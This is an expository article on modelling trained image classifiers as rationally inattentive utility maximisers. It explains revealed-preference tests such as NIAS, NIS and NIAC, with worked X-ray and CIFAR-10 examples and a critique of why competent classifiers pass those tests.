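# Trained neural networks as utility maximisers: can a cost-benefit trade-off explain a model's errors?

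## What does it mean to call a classifier's errors rational?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as chest X-rays into "pneumonia" or "clear". Many image classifiers are neural networks, which learn to sort from labelled examples, and all of them make errors. Since 2021 a small number of engineers and economists have described those errors with rational inattention, a theory economists first developed for people. In this theory an agent sees only a noisy signal of the state of the world. It can get a clearer signal by giving up some utility, and then takes the action with the highest expected utility. The agent still makes mistakes, but economists call them rational if avoiding them would have lost the agent more utility than it gained.

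Applied to a network, the theory is an as-if model. It is meant to match the network's outputs by treating the network as if it were an agent that weighs the benefits of information against its costs. It does not describe the arithmetic that produces those outputs, and whether such a match explains anything is a separate dispute.

### The record of a network's errors

An engineer trains a network by adjusting its parameters to lower a training loss, a formula that penalises each output given the true class. The output is usually a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each class. A further rule turns scores into a label, such as choosing "pneumonia" whenever its score passes some threshold. When one class is rare, or when errors on it do more harm, engineers often multiply its penalties by a class weight. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025), in *Modeling Machine Learning*, retrained a well-known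 chest X-ray network on data in which only 1.3% of the images were labelled pneumonia. An earlier version of that network used a loss that weighted pneumonia images about 99 times as heavily as images without pneumonia.

Engineers then run the trained network on a test set of images that they held back from training. They count how often it predicts each class for images of each true class, and record the counts in a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. Dividing every entry by the number of test images gives the performance data, which are the joint frequencies of true and predicted classes.

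Economists call the same object state-dependent stochastic choice data, and they value it because ordinary records of choice omit what was true when the choice was made. *Measuring and Modeling Attention* (Caplin, 2016) gives the example of someone who picks an orange when an apple was also on offer. The person may prefer oranges, or may not have noticed the apple. Caplin credits the economists Block and Marschak with recognising this problem in 1960, when they distinguished an object's "perceptibility" from its "desirability" and warned that choices alone do not separate the two. The problem is serious for revealed preference, the method of inferring what an agent wants from what it chooses. A record of both what was true and what the agent chose makes it possible to study perception and preference separately. Such records of human choices are hard to obtain outside laboratories and a few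 settings such as sport, but every routine evaluation of a classifier produces one.

### A nine-to-one example

In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 X-rays show pneumonia, and a hospital regards a missed pneumonia as nine times as bad as a false alarm. The prior, the probability of pneumonia before anyone looks at a particular image, is 20%. A utility function expresses the hospital's judgement by assigning a number to each pair of true class and prediction: 0 for a correct label, −1 for a false alarm and −9 for a miss.

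Let *p* be the probability of pneumonia in a group of X-rays after the signal has come in. The label "pneumonia" has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, since it does harm only when the patient is healthy. The label "clear" has an expected cost of 9*p*. The first cost is smaller whenever *p* exceeds 10%, so "pneumonia" is the right label for any such group.

Two networks label the same 1,000 images as follows.

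| | Labelled "pneumonia" | Labelled "clear" | Correct labels | Total cost at nine to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 180 ill, 420 healthy (30% ill) | 20 ill, 380 healthy (5% ill) | 56% | 600 |
| Network B | 65 ill, 35 healthy (65% ill) | 135 ill, 765 healthy (15% ill) | 83% | 1,250 |

The percentages of ill patients in the table are revealed posteriors. A posterior is the probability of a state after the signal, and Bayes's rule computes it from the prior and the chance of that signal in each state. Network A labels 90% of ill patients and 52.5% of healthy patients "pneumonia". With a prior of 20%, the posterior probability of illness given that label is 30%.

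Network A's "pneumonia" label is wrong for 70% of those 600 images, but it is still the best label for them. Changing them all to "clear" would remove 420 false alarms but add 180 misses, at a cost of 1,620. Network B is far more accurate, but its "clear" label is a mistake because 15% of the patients who receive it are ill, which is above the threshold. Those 135 misses cost 1,215, while relabelling the whole group "pneumonia" would cost 765. Network B would serve this hospital better if it labelled every X-ray "pneumonia", although its accuracy would then drop to 20%.

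If the hospital counted both errors equally, the threshold would rise to 50%. Network A's "pneumonia" label would then be a mistake, and both of network B's labels would be right. An error is therefore rational only relative to a utility function. An observer who does not know the hospital's priorities can still work out which priorities would make each network's labels optimal. Network A's labels are optimal if a miss is between about 2.3 and 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and network B's are optimal if it is between about 0.5 and 5.7 times as bad. In this simple form of revealed preference, the errors narrow down the utility function but leave a range of candidates that fit equally well.

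### Three meanings of "rational"

The example so far concerns only whether the label is the best one given the signal that the network's processing extracts from an image. Caplin and Martin (2015), in *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception*, showed that optimal use of a signal can be tested from observed choices by checking that no wholesale switch from one action to another would raise the agent's utility. The switch has to be wholesale because the observer does not see the signal. Network A's scores might well divide its 600 "pneumonia" cases into likelier and less likely ones, and relabelling only some of them might then save money, but a table of labels isn't enough to establish that.

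This is a modest standard of rationality. In the earlier working paper of the same title, Caplin and Martin (2011) allowed for failures of memory, selective attention and crude rules of thumb, provided that the agent understands how its perceptions, however limited, relate to consequences. A program that labelled all 1,000 X-rays "pneumonia" without examining them would pass at nine to one, because the prior of 20% is already above the threshold. Caplin and colleagues note that a network that fails can be repaired with one line of code that swaps the bad label for the better one wherever it occurs.

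A much more demanding claim is that the signal is the best one available. The theory began with a similar idea. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, proposed that people's actions depend on their observations through a channel of finite capacity, as measured by Claude Shannon's theory of information. *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017) states the hypothesis that the decision maker's signal is the most valuable one for the decision at hand among all signals that carry no more information in Shannon's sense. The general version, called capacity-constrained learning, drops Shannon's measure and assumes only some fixed set of feasible signals. It resembles the ordinary picture of training, in which the procedure finds the best classifier that the design and the data permit.

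Suppose the engineers trained network A with the nine-to-one loss. They then train the same design on the same images, but weight both kinds of error equally. The resulting network C labels 170 images "pneumonia" (140 of them ill) and 830 "clear" (60 of them ill). Under the hospital's nine-to-one loss, network C has a total loss of 30 + (9 × 60) = 570, compared with 600 for network A. The design could therefore produce a better signal for the hospital's objective than network A's, even though network A was trained on that objective. Capacity-constrained learning does not hold for this pair.

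Costly learning, the remaining claim, may still be true of them. Here the agent picks the signal with the best balance of expected utility and information cost, and the information cost of network C's signal may have been too high at nine to one. The signal would have saved 30 there (in units of one false alarm), so it was not worth having if its extra information cost was above 30. At equal costs, network A's signal is so weak that the best use of it is to call everything "clear", for a loss of 200, compared with 90 using network C's signal. The saving of 110 justifies any extra information cost up to that amount. An extra information cost of 70, for example, makes both outcomes optimal. If the two savings had been reversed, no information cost could have made both outcomes optimal, so costly learning is a testable claim. The formal conditions extend the same comparison to any number of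 networks.

Costly learning is a looser claim than capacity-constrained learning. Caplin and colleagues point out that a fixed set of feasible signals is equivalent to a cost of zero for every signal in the set and an infinite cost for every other, so costly learning can accommodate anything that capacity-constrained learning can. Both also require optimal use of the signal. A network can therefore pass the tests for optimal signal use and costly learning but fail the test for capacity-constrained learning, and a report that its errors are "rational" means little until one knows which of the three claims was tested.

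### From people to networks

Economists treated ignorance as a sensible choice well before Sims. Caplin credits George Stigler with the first such model, a 1961 analysis of buyers searching for a price. In that tradition the cost of information was visible, such as a trip to another shop. Sims placed the limit in the agent's own processing of information, to explain why the economy responds slowly and late to policy changes.

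Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, stress that an inattentive agent cannot avoid mistakes but can choose which kinds to minimise. Their example is a manager who sets prices without knowing market conditions. If she attends mostly to states of low demand, her prices will be precise in those states and less precise in the others. The pattern of her errors follows from her profits, how often each state occurs and the cost of attention, rather than being assumed in advance. For a classifier, the analogous prediction is that changing the class weights changes the kinds of errors it makes as well as their number.

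Much of this work relied on Shannon's formula for the cost of information. Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, did not need that formula. They asked how far apparent mistakes reflect irrationality and how far they reflect a reasonable trade-off between the cost of information and its benefits, and they described every pattern of mistakes that some information cost could explain. Together with Caplin and Martin's result of the same year, this gave economists a test that needs only performance data from several decision problems and does not require the decision maker to be human.

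In *Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification*, the engineers Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) applied the test to 200 trained networks of five standard designs, which sorted small colour photographs into ten classes. They knew of no earlier attempt to analyse trained networks with economic tools. They treated the true class as the state and the predicted class as the action. The utility function was unknown, so they searched for utilities and costs that would rationalise the networks' behaviour by making it optimal.

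Engineers would like a confidence score of 0.3 to mean a 30% chance of pneumonia, but class weights change what the score means. Under the usual loss, with pneumonia weighted nine to one, a score of 0.5 minimises the expected penalty for a patient with a 10% chance of pneumonia. *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022) addresses this problem with an "anthropomorphic model", which treats the inflated score as a sensible response to the weights. This makes it possible to work back from the score to the probability.

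Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy infer the utility function from the errors. Caplin and his co-authors, in the 2025 paper, take it to be the training loss, which the experimenter knows and can change at will, and infer only the cost. Fixing the utility function in advance leaves less room to make the model fit, so a pass is more informative. However, this approach assumes that the loss in the code correctly describes what the trained network's outputs are optimal for.

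### Where the noise lies

Rational inattention requires randomness, since the same state must sometimes lead to one signal and sometimes to another. Human judgment can vary in this way. For example, a radiologist may read the same faint shadow differently on two mornings. A trained network, however, usually produces the same scores whenever it is given the same image.

The variation comes from which X-ray the network is shown. "Pneumonia" is a single state in the model, but it covers many different X-rays, some obvious and some barely distinguishable from a healthy lung. The network gives each X-ray a fixed answer. When the analyst pools these answers, they look like a random signal from a single state, so the analyst can write that a case of pneumonia receives the label "pneumonia" with probability 90%.

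Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy built their data this way. For each network, they averaged the scores over all the test images of each true class, which reduced 10,000 images to a ten-by-ten table. The averaging discards how scores vary among images of the same class. The model is given the same 12% for cats classed as dogs whether the network is certain that 12% of the cats are dogs and the rest are not, or gives every cat a score of 0.12 for "dog".

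Training also adds some randomness, because two runs of the same procedure yield somewhat different networks. Caplin and colleagues trained their X-ray network 400 times for each class weight and averaged the predictions for each image, so that chance differences between runs would not affect comparisons between weights. The remaining variation in their performance data is again between patients.

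A revealed posterior of 30% is thus a frequency among X-rays that share a label, not a measure of doubt about any one of them. Because the model describes only groups of images, it can imply that 20 missed cases in 1,000 are tolerable given the effort of finding them, but it cannot explain why the network missed those 20 patients and not 20 others. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy call their model "image-independent" and consider this an advantage, since methods that explain single decisions need a new analysis for each image.

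The analysis can also be applied to smaller groups of images. Caplin and his co-authors observe that one can condition the data on characteristics of the cases, and Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy suggest replacing the class label with features of the image. An analyst could then measure the error rate for cats photographed in long grass. But a single image has no error rate to model, because the network always gives it the same answer, so explaining why the network called a particular cat a dog requires another method.

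## How is a pattern of errors tested against a cost-benefit trade-off?

A test of costly learning needs performance data from at least two trained networks. If there is only one, and its labels make the best use of its signal, some information cost always fits, because the analyst can assume that every other signal was too costly. With two networks, each one's signal is an option that the other did not use, and the assumed costs must explain why. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy call it a crucial constraint that the modelled agents share one cost function, though their utility functions may differ. If each network could have its own cost function, any set of networks that make the best use of their signals would pass the test.

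### The agent's two choices

The agent starts with a prior μ, which the model sets equal to the shares of the true classes in the test set. A signal then moves the agent to a posterior γ, which gives class *y* the probability γ(y). Signals matter to the decision only through the posteriors they lead to, so economists describe a signal as a list of posteriors, each with its probability Q(γ). The list has to obey Bayes's rule, which means that the posteriors average out to the prior:

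Σ_γ Q(γ) γ(y) = μ(y) for every true class *y*.

The agent chooses a signal and then a prediction, and analysts solve the problem backwards. At a given posterior, the best prediction *a* is the one with the highest expected utility, Σ_y γ(y) u(a, y), where u(a, y) is the utility of predicting *a* when the truth is *y*. Averaging over the posteriors gives the value of the whole signal:

V(Q, u) = Σ_γ Q(γ) max_a Σ_y γ(y) u(a, y).

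Under costly learning, the agent picks the signal that maximises V(Q, u) − K(Q), where K(Q) is the information cost. Under capacity-constrained learning there is no K, and the agent maximises V(Q, u) over a fixed set of feasible signals.

The analyst observes the performance data P(a, y), for prediction *a* and true class *y*, but not Q or K. From these data the analyst builds a revealed signal, which stands in for the actual signal and has one posterior for each label. If P(a) is the share of images that receive prediction *a*, the revealed posterior for that prediction is P(a, y)/P(a), and it occurs with probability P(a). In the hospital example, network A's revealed posteriors are 30% for 60% of the images and 5% for the other 40%, and their weighted average is the prior of 20%.

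### Testing the use of the signal

NIAS, the condition for optimal use of a signal, compares each prediction with every alternative on the images that received it:

Σ_y P(a, y) u(a, y) ≥ Σ_y P(a, y) u(b, y) for every prediction *a* in the data and every alternative *b*.

In words, relabelling all the *a* images as *b* would not raise utility. A classifier with ten classes faces 90 such comparisons.

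An agent that uses its signal well must satisfy NIAS, because at each posterior where it predicts *a*, that prediction does at least as well as *b*. The images labelled *a* are a mixture of the images at those posteriors, so *a* also does at least as well as *b* on the mixture.

The converse takes one construction. Suppose that the data satisfy NIAS, and imagine an agent whose signal is exactly the revealed signal. When this agent arrives at the revealed posterior for *a*, NIAS guarantees that predicting *a* is optimal. The imagined agent therefore behaves optimally and produces the observed data, which is all that the claim requires. (An agent that values all outcomes equally also passes, as it passes every test of this kind, so analysts set that case aside.)

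### Testing for a fixed capacity

The remaining tests ask what one network could have gained from another's signal. For networks *m* and *n*, with utility functions u_m and u_n and performance data P_m and P_n, define

V(m, n) = Σ_a max_b Σ_y P_n(a, y) u_m(b, y).

This is the value of network *n*'s revealed signal to an agent with network *m*'s utility function. The formula takes the maximum because the agent keeps the groups into which network *n* sorted the images but can give each group whichever label is best under its own utility function.

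Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, showed that performance data fit capacity-constrained learning if and only if

Σ_a Σ_y P_m(a, y) u_m(a, y) ≥ V(m, n) for every *m* and *n*.

This condition is called no improving (action or attention) switches, or NIS. The left side of the inequality is the utility that network *m* obtained. When *n* is the same network as *m*, the inequality rules out gains from relabelling alone, which is the NIAS condition. When they differ, it rules out gains from using the other network's signal. The machine learning version of the between-network part is called "strongly loss adapted".

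If the data satisfy NIS, a feasible set containing only the revealed signals fits them, because each network then has the best signal in the set. To prove the converse, suppose capacity-constrained learning is true. The networks' actual signals may be more informative than the revealed ones. Network *m*'s revealed signal is still worth exactly as much to it as its actual signal, because its labels were already optimal. Its actual signal is worth at least as much to it as network *n*'s actual signal, which was also feasible. Network *n*'s actual signal is in turn worth at least as much to network *m* as network *n*'s revealed signal, which is the same signal with some detail blurred. So network *m* cannot gain from network *n*'s revealed signal, and NIS holds.

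### Two classifiers, one right 70% of the time and one 90%

An example shows how far an information cost can account for data that fail NIS. Two classifiers sort images into two equally common classes. Classifier A correctly labels 70% of the images in each class, and classifier B correctly labels 90%. A correct answer has utility s_A for A and s_B for B, and a wrong answer has zero utility for both.

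| | With A's signal | With B's signal |
|---|---|---|
| Value to A | 0.7 s_A | 0.9 s_A |
| Value to B | 0.7 s_B | 0.9 s_B |

Both classifiers satisfy NIAS as long as correct answers have some value, since swapping the labels would make most answers wrong. The pair fails NIS because A would do better with B's signal, and a fixed capacity cannot explain why A did not use that signal.

A cost might explain the pattern of errors. Let *k* be the extra cost of B's signal over A's. Classifier A gains nothing by switching to B's signal if 0.7 s_A ≥ 0.9 s_A − *k*, so *k* must be at least 0.2 s_A. Classifier B gains nothing by switching to A's signal if 0.9 s_B − *k* ≥ 0.7 s_B, so *k* must be at most 0.2 s_B. Some *k* meets both conditions exactly when s_A is no larger than s_B.

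With s_A = 1 and s_B = 2, any extra cost between 0.2 and 0.4 can explain the errors. With s_A = 2 and s_B = 1, the classifier with more at stake has learned less, and the extra cost would have to be at least 0.4 and at most 0.2, which is impossible. Together the two classifiers obtain 0.7 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.3. If they traded signals, they would obtain 0.9 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.5. The total information cost would not change, because the same two signals would still be in use, so no cost function can justify forgoing the extra 0.2.

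Whether this pair passes the test depends entirely on the stakes, s_A and s_B. An analyst who does not know the stakes and may choose them can always make the pair pass by setting s_B larger than s_A.

The same arithmetic covers any experiment with two equally common classes and a single reward for being right. Under NIS, accuracy must then be the same at every level of reward, while the costly-learning model requires only that accuracy never fall as the reward rises. Caplin, Martin and their co-authors checked both requirements on people. In an experiment by the economists Mark Dean and Nathaniel Neligh, 52 participants looked at 100 coloured balls and judged whether 49 or 51 of them were red. A correct answer earned a 5%, 40%, 70% or 95% chance of a cash prize, and accuracy at those rewards was 67%, 71%, 72% and 75%. Participants could evidently have been more accurate at the lowest reward,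 so a fixed capacity does not fit the results (p < 0.01), but a learning cost does. Using the more accurate signal from the 40% problem in the 5% problem would have raised the chance of winning by about 0.2 percentage points, while using the 5% problem's signal in the 40% problem would have lowered it by 1.6.

Sampling error is important when testing NIS because no finite set of answers will show exactly equal accuracy. The revised *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports the size of each violation separately from the confidence that it is real. In the ball experiment, the largest available gain was about 9% of the maximum possible earnings. In another experiment, where people estimated the size of an angle, it was around 2% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. NIS therefore describes the angle task reasonably well but the counting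 task poorly. The revised paper suggests that accuracy in judging angles has a perceptual limit that extra effort does not change.

### Cycles, and how to check them all

NIAC extends the trade between classifiers A and B to any number of networks. Arrange some of the networks in a circle and let each take over the revealed signal of its neighbour. For every such cycle 1, 2, …, J, with network 1 following network J, NIAC requires

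V(1, 1) + V(2, 2) + … + V(J, J) ≥ V(1, 2) + V(2, 3) + … + V(J, 1).

Total expected utility must not rise when the signals move around the circle. Caplin and Dean proved that choices are consistent with costly learning if and only if they satisfy both NIAS and NIAC.

NIAC must hold if each network balances utility against cost. In that case, V(1, 1) − K_1 is at least V(1, 2) − K_2, and likewise for each of the others. Adding these inequalities around the circle puts every network's cost once on each side, so the costs cancel and leave NIAC. An analyst can therefore test for a trade-off without measuring the costs.

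Caplin and colleagues illustrate a failure with two loss functions, in the X-ray paper. The entries below are expected losses, so lower is better.

| | Signal from training with loss 1 | Signal from training with loss 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluated with loss 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Evaluated with loss 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

Training with loss 2 produced the better signal for both purposes. That alone violates NIS, but it might only mean that the better signal has a higher cost. The extra cost must be at least 1 to explain why training with loss 1 did not produce that signal, but at most 0.5 to explain why training with loss 2 did, since the alternative was only 0.5 worse. Swapping the two signals would cut the combined loss from 1.5 to 1, so the data fail NIAC. They would have passed if the bottom-left entry had been 1.5 or more.

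Checking each pair is not enough when there are more than two networks, because three networks can fail the test even if every pair passes. Let d(m, n) = V(m, m) − V(m, n) be what network *m* would lose by using network *n*'s signal in place of its own, with a negative number meaning a gain. Suppose that d(1, 2) = −1, d(2, 3) = −1 and d(3, 1) = 1, while in the opposite direction d(2, 1) = 2, d(3, 2) = 2 and d(1, 3) = 1. If any two networks swapped signals, their total value would fall. But if network 1 used network 2's signal, network 2 used network 3's and network 3 used network 1's, the total would rise by 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

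The number of cycles grows very fast with the number of networks, and ten networks form more than a million. Caplin and colleagues avoid listing them by treating each network as a point and d(m, n) as the length of a one-way road from *m* to *n*. Some lengths are negative. A round trip with a negative total length is a cycle of switches that raises total utility, so NIAC holds exactly when no such trip exists.

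The Floyd-Warshall algorithm, a standard procedure for finding shortest routes, determines whether the data satisfy NIAC. It starts with a table of direct distances between networks. It then allows routes to pass through network 1, and replaces the entry for *m* to *n* wherever the distance from *m* to 1 plus the distance from 1 to *n* is shorter. It repeats this step for each of the other networks, using the updated table each time. The data fail NIAC if any entry on the table's diagonal, which records trips from a network back to itself, becomes negative. In the three-network example, allowing stopovers at 1 and 2 gives a trip from 3 back to 3 with length 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so the data fail. Ten networks require 1,000 comparisons.

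The map also shows why passing NIAC is sufficient. If there are no negative round trips, every pair of networks has a well-defined shortest distance. Fix one network as the destination and let the cost of each network's signal be its shortest distance to that destination. The shortest route from *m* cannot be longer than the route that goes to *n* first, so K_m ≤ d(m, n) + K_n. This means that network *m* would not gain utility, net of cost, by switching to network *n*'s signal. Adding a large enough constant to every cost removes any negative ones.

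Caplin and colleagues liken NIS and NIAC to the weak and generalised axioms of revealed preference, which test whether a shopper's purchases fit some utility function. An analyst of shoppers observes prices and infers utility, whereas Caplin and colleagues know the utility function and infer the prices.

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy use a solver to search for all the utilities and costs at once. A network with ten classes contributes 100 unknown utilities and one unknown cost, which must satisfy NIAS for each network and the requirement on costs for each pair of networks. Because the costs appear explicitly, the solver doesn't need to search over cycles. The inequalities define a convex set, a shape without dents or holes, and fast methods exist for finding a point in such a set or showing that it is empty.

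### What the tests recover

When the data pass the tests, the analyst gets a set of possible utility functions and a set of possible costs for the modelled agent, rather than one of each. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy state that every member of their feasible set explains the networks' decisions equally well, and that the set shrinks to a point only as the number of networks grows without limit.

A worked example in the lecture slides *Revealed Bayesian Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022) shows what such a set looks like. The example is abstract, but in terms of classifiers it has two equally common classes. In problem 1 the agent must choose a label. In problem 2 it may also abstain, for instance by referring the image to a doctor. A correct label is worth 1, a wrong label 0, and abstaining is worth an unknown amount *v* whichever class is correct. The performance data are as follows.

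| | Truth is class 1 | Truth is class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1, label 1 | 40% | 10% |
| Problem 1, label 2 | 10% | 40% |
| Problem 2, label 1 | 25% | 0% |
| Problem 2, label 2 | 5% | 20% |
| Problem 2, abstain | 20% | 30% |

NIAS already bounds *v*, the value of abstaining. When the agent abstains, class 2 is correct 60% of the time, so label 2 would have been worth 0.6 and *v* must be at least 0.6. When the agent uses label 2 in problem 2, it is right 80% of the time, so *v* must be at most 0.8.

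Swapping the signals between the two problems gives bounds on the difference in their costs. In problem 1 the agent obtains 0.8 with its own signal and would obtain 0.75 with the signal from problem 2, so the signal from problem 1 can cost at most 0.05 more than the other. In problem 2 the agent obtains 0.45 + 0.5*v* with its own signal and would obtain 0.8 with the signal from problem 1, so the signal from problem 1 must cost at least 0.35 − 0.5*v* more. If *v* is 0.6, the extra cost is exactly 0.05. If *v* is 0.8, it can be anything from −0.05 to 0.05, so the data do not determine which signal costs more.

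Stronger assumptions allow fewer values of *v*. Costly learning allows every *v* from 0.6 to 0.8. Capacity-constrained learning requires the two observed signals to cost the same, which is possible only if *v* is between 0.7 and 0.8. A third model, fixed learning, assumes that the signal does not change with the problem, so the agent only uses the same information differently. This requires *v* to be exactly 0.8. A network would fit this model if changing its class weights changed the labels it assigns but not its underlying ability to tell the classes apart.

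In this example, the analyst can determine the exact value of abstaining only by assuming that learning never responds to incentives. All three models fit the data, so the data do not justify that assumption over the looser ones.

Costs are even less certain for signals that no network used. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy give each unused signal the lowest cost at which no network in the data would have done better by using it. Any higher cost, even an infinite one, fits the data equally well. Predicting how a network would behave under a new objective requires some assumption about these costs, and the tests give only a lower limit.

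### What a revealed posterior leaves out

In problem 1, label 1 is right 80% of the time, but the agent may not be 80% sure each time it uses the label. In the fixed-learning solution, the agent's posterior for class 1 is 100% for a quarter of the images, 60% for another quarter and 20% for the remaining half. Because the agent cannot abstain in problem 1, it gives label 1 both to the images it is certain about and to those at 60%, and the analyst sees the average of 80%. In problem 2, the agent abstains on the images at 60% and gives label 1 only to those it is certain about.

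The revealed posterior therefore averages all the posteriors that lead to the same label. In *Rationalizable learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025) ask how much an analyst can still infer about what the agent knew. They start from the requirement that any candidate for the agent's knowledge must rationalise the data. In the earlier working paper, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2023) build on the statistician David Blackwell's mean-preserving spread, which replaces one posterior with several that have the same average. They also require optimality, which means that the label in the data must remain the best choice at every new posterior, as explained in the lecture slides.

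This limits which posteriors could produce the 80%. In problem 1, label 1 is optimal only when class 1 is at least 50% likely, so no image in the group can have a posterior of 30%. The most informative possibility is that the agent was certain of class 1 for 60% of the images in the group and completely undecided about the other 40%. The least informative is that it was 80% sure of every image. The data from problem 1 are compatible with both, and with many possibilities in between.

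The tests use the revealed signal, which is the least informative signal that could have produced the data. This makes them lenient, because network *n*'s actual signal may be worth more to network *m* than V(m, n), so the analyst may miss some improving switches. A failed test is still valid, because the improving switches that the analyst does find were available to the networks.

Caplin and colleagues test the X-ray network's confidence scores rather than its final labels, partly because scores give stronger tests and sharper estimates of what the network has learned. Scores can separate images the network is 60% sure about from those it is certain about, even when both get the same label. But if every image has its own score, each revealed posterior comes from a single image and is either 0 or 1, which would make the network look perfectly informed. The analyst then has to pool images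 with similar scores, which loses some of the distinctions between them.

### What a specific cost function adds

Everything so far allows any cost function whatever. Economists who want sharper predictions usually assume Shannon's measure, mutual information, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about the true class:

I = Σ_a Σ_y P(a, y) log [P(a, y) / (P(a) μ(y))].

Base-2 logarithms give information in bits. Classifier A, which is 70% accurate, extracts about 0.12 bits per image, and classifier B, which is 90% accurate, extracts about 0.53. In Sims's fixed-capacity model, the agent may use any signal for which I is at most C. In the other version, each unit of information lowers the agent's expected utility by λ.

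That price turns a loose restriction into a tight one. If a correct answer is worth *s* and the classes are equally common, the accuracy *p* that maximises utility minus cost satisfies

log [p / (1 − p)] = s / λ,

with natural logarithms and λ as the price per natural unit. The logarithm of the odds of being right is proportional to the stake. Classifier A's odds are 7 to 3 and classifier B's are 9 to 1, and the ratio of their logarithms is about 2.6. A Shannon cost therefore rationalises the pair only if s_B is 2.6 times s_A, whereas the general model is satisfied with any s_B at least as large as s_A. The formula also predicts new cases. A classifier with a stake of 2 s_A should have odds of 49 to 9, or an accuracy of 84%. NIAC alone would put its accuracy somewhere between 70% and 90%, if s_B is larger than 2 s_A.

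Data that comfortably pass the general test can still be far from the predictions of its best-known special case, the stricter Shannon model. In the ball experiment, participants' odds of being right were about 2 to 1 at the lowest reward. The next reward was eight times as large, so a Shannon cost would predict odds of 2 to the eighth power, or 256 to 1, and an accuracy above 99%. Actual accuracy was 71%. These answers were pooled from 52 people whose costs may well have differed, so the comparison does not refute the Shannon model for any one of them.

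Posterior-separable costs are a narrower class than the general model allows, but a broader one than Shannon's measure, which is one example. Each posterior has a cost, which may depend on the prior, and the cost of a signal is the average over its posteriors. An analyst can therefore apply what one signal reveals about costs to other signals that share some of its posteriors, which the general model does not permit. *Posterior-Mean Separable Costs of Information Acquisition* (Mensch and Malik, 2023) derives testable conditions for a related class, in which costs are linear in the distribution of the state's posterior expected value. It considers decisions in which only that expected value matters, as when a prediction's payoff depends on the expected severity of a disease.

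Caplin and colleagues leave such refinements for later work on machine learning. They test broad classes of models rather than estimate a particular cost function, because they consider the modelling of trained networks to be at an early stage. Even a correct cost function would be of limited use to an analyst who did not know the stakes. In the formula above, any accuracy between 50% and 100% fits a Shannon cost for some stake *s*, so assuming a Shannon cost rules out none of these accuracies unless the analyst knows *s* independently.

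## Do image classifiers pass the test, and could they have failed it?

Every group of image classifiers that Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy tested satisfied both NIAS and NIAC. The photographs came from CIFAR-10, a public collection of 60,000 images in ten classes, including ships, trucks, cats and dogs. The networks were trained on 50,000 of the images and tested on the other 10,000, with 1,000 in each class.

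The five designs included a 16-layer network called VGG16. The study used three learning-rate schedules, which change how far each step moves the parameters as training goes on. Each test compared 20 networks of the same design, trained for between 10 and 200 epochs (passes through the training images). The solver used the tables of average confidence scores to look for a separate utility function for each network and one cost function shared by all 20. In a stricter variant, the networks also share one utility function, but each has its own multiplier on the cost.

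An earlier version of the paper, *Behavioral Economics Approach to Interpretable Deep Image Classification* (2021), describes tests on five smaller networks with one to eight convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy trained them in three separate phases, lasting 125, 60 and 30 epochs. The five networks from each phase passed, and so did all 15 together. The paper also gives a margin for each phase, which is the largest amount by which the data can satisfy every inequality at once, relative to the size of the utilities. The margins were 0.079 after 125 epochs, 0.026 after 60 and 0.051 after 30. The paper gives no margin for all 15 together, a calculation that took more than 24 hours.

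Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy call this result remarkable and conclude that such networks are equivalent to rationally inattentive utility maximisers. How remarkable it is depends on what it would have taken to fail the test. They acknowledge that passing is trivial if there is only one network or if every outcome has a utility of zero. To exclude the second case, they required the inequalities to hold by a small margin, about 0.0001 when utilities lie between 0 and 1, but this leaves a great many other ways to pass.

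### Why competent classifiers pass

Plain accuracy, which gives 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, is an obvious candidate for a single utility function *u* that satisfies NIAS for every network in a test. It satisfies NIAS whenever the most common true class under each label is the class that the label names. On CIFAR-10, this means that the average "cat" score must be higher for cats than for dogs, ships or any other class, and likewise for the other nine labels. A network that is barely better than guessing can meet this condition, for example by giving the right class an average score of 19% and each of the nine wrong classes 9%.

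NIAC then follows from the inequalities alone, although Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy do not make this argument. Let V_k be network *k*'s expected utility under *u*. The network's labels already make the best use of its signal under *u*, so V_k is also the highest expected utility that any other network with utility function *u* could get from that signal.

Multiplying *u* by a positive factor f_k for each network *k* does not change which label is best, so NIAS still holds. The value of network *j*'s signal to network *k* becomes f_k V_j.

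We can choose factors f_k that rise with each network's expected utility V_k. NIAC requires that the total Σ f_k V_k not increase when the signals move around a cycle, so that each factor multiplies some other network's V. A sum of products is highest when the largest factor multiplies the largest value, the second-largest multiplies the second-largest, and so on. Moving the signals therefore cannot raise the total, and NIAC holds.

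It is also easy to write down a cost that works. Set f_k equal to V_k, and let network *k*'s signal cost V_k²/2. Net of cost, network *k* obtains V_k² − V_k²/2 from its own signal and V_k V_j − V_j²/2 from network *j*'s. The difference is

(V_k − V_j)²/2,

which is never negative. For three networks with accuracies of 50%, 70% and 80%, the costs are 0.125, 0.245 and 0.320, and the utilities net of cost are as follows.

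| | With the 50% network's signal | With the 70% network's signal | With the 80% network's signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% network (a correct label is worth 0.5) | 0.125 | 0.105 | 0.080 |
| 70% network (worth 0.7) | 0.225 | 0.245 | 0.240 |
| 80% network (worth 0.8) | 0.275 | 0.315 | 0.320 |

Each network does best with its own signal because the model assumes that the more accurate networks had more to gain from being right. The argument does not depend on how the networks came by their accuracies. If a lottery had assigned accuracies of 50%, 70% and 80% to three programs, the same costs would rationalise those accuracies.

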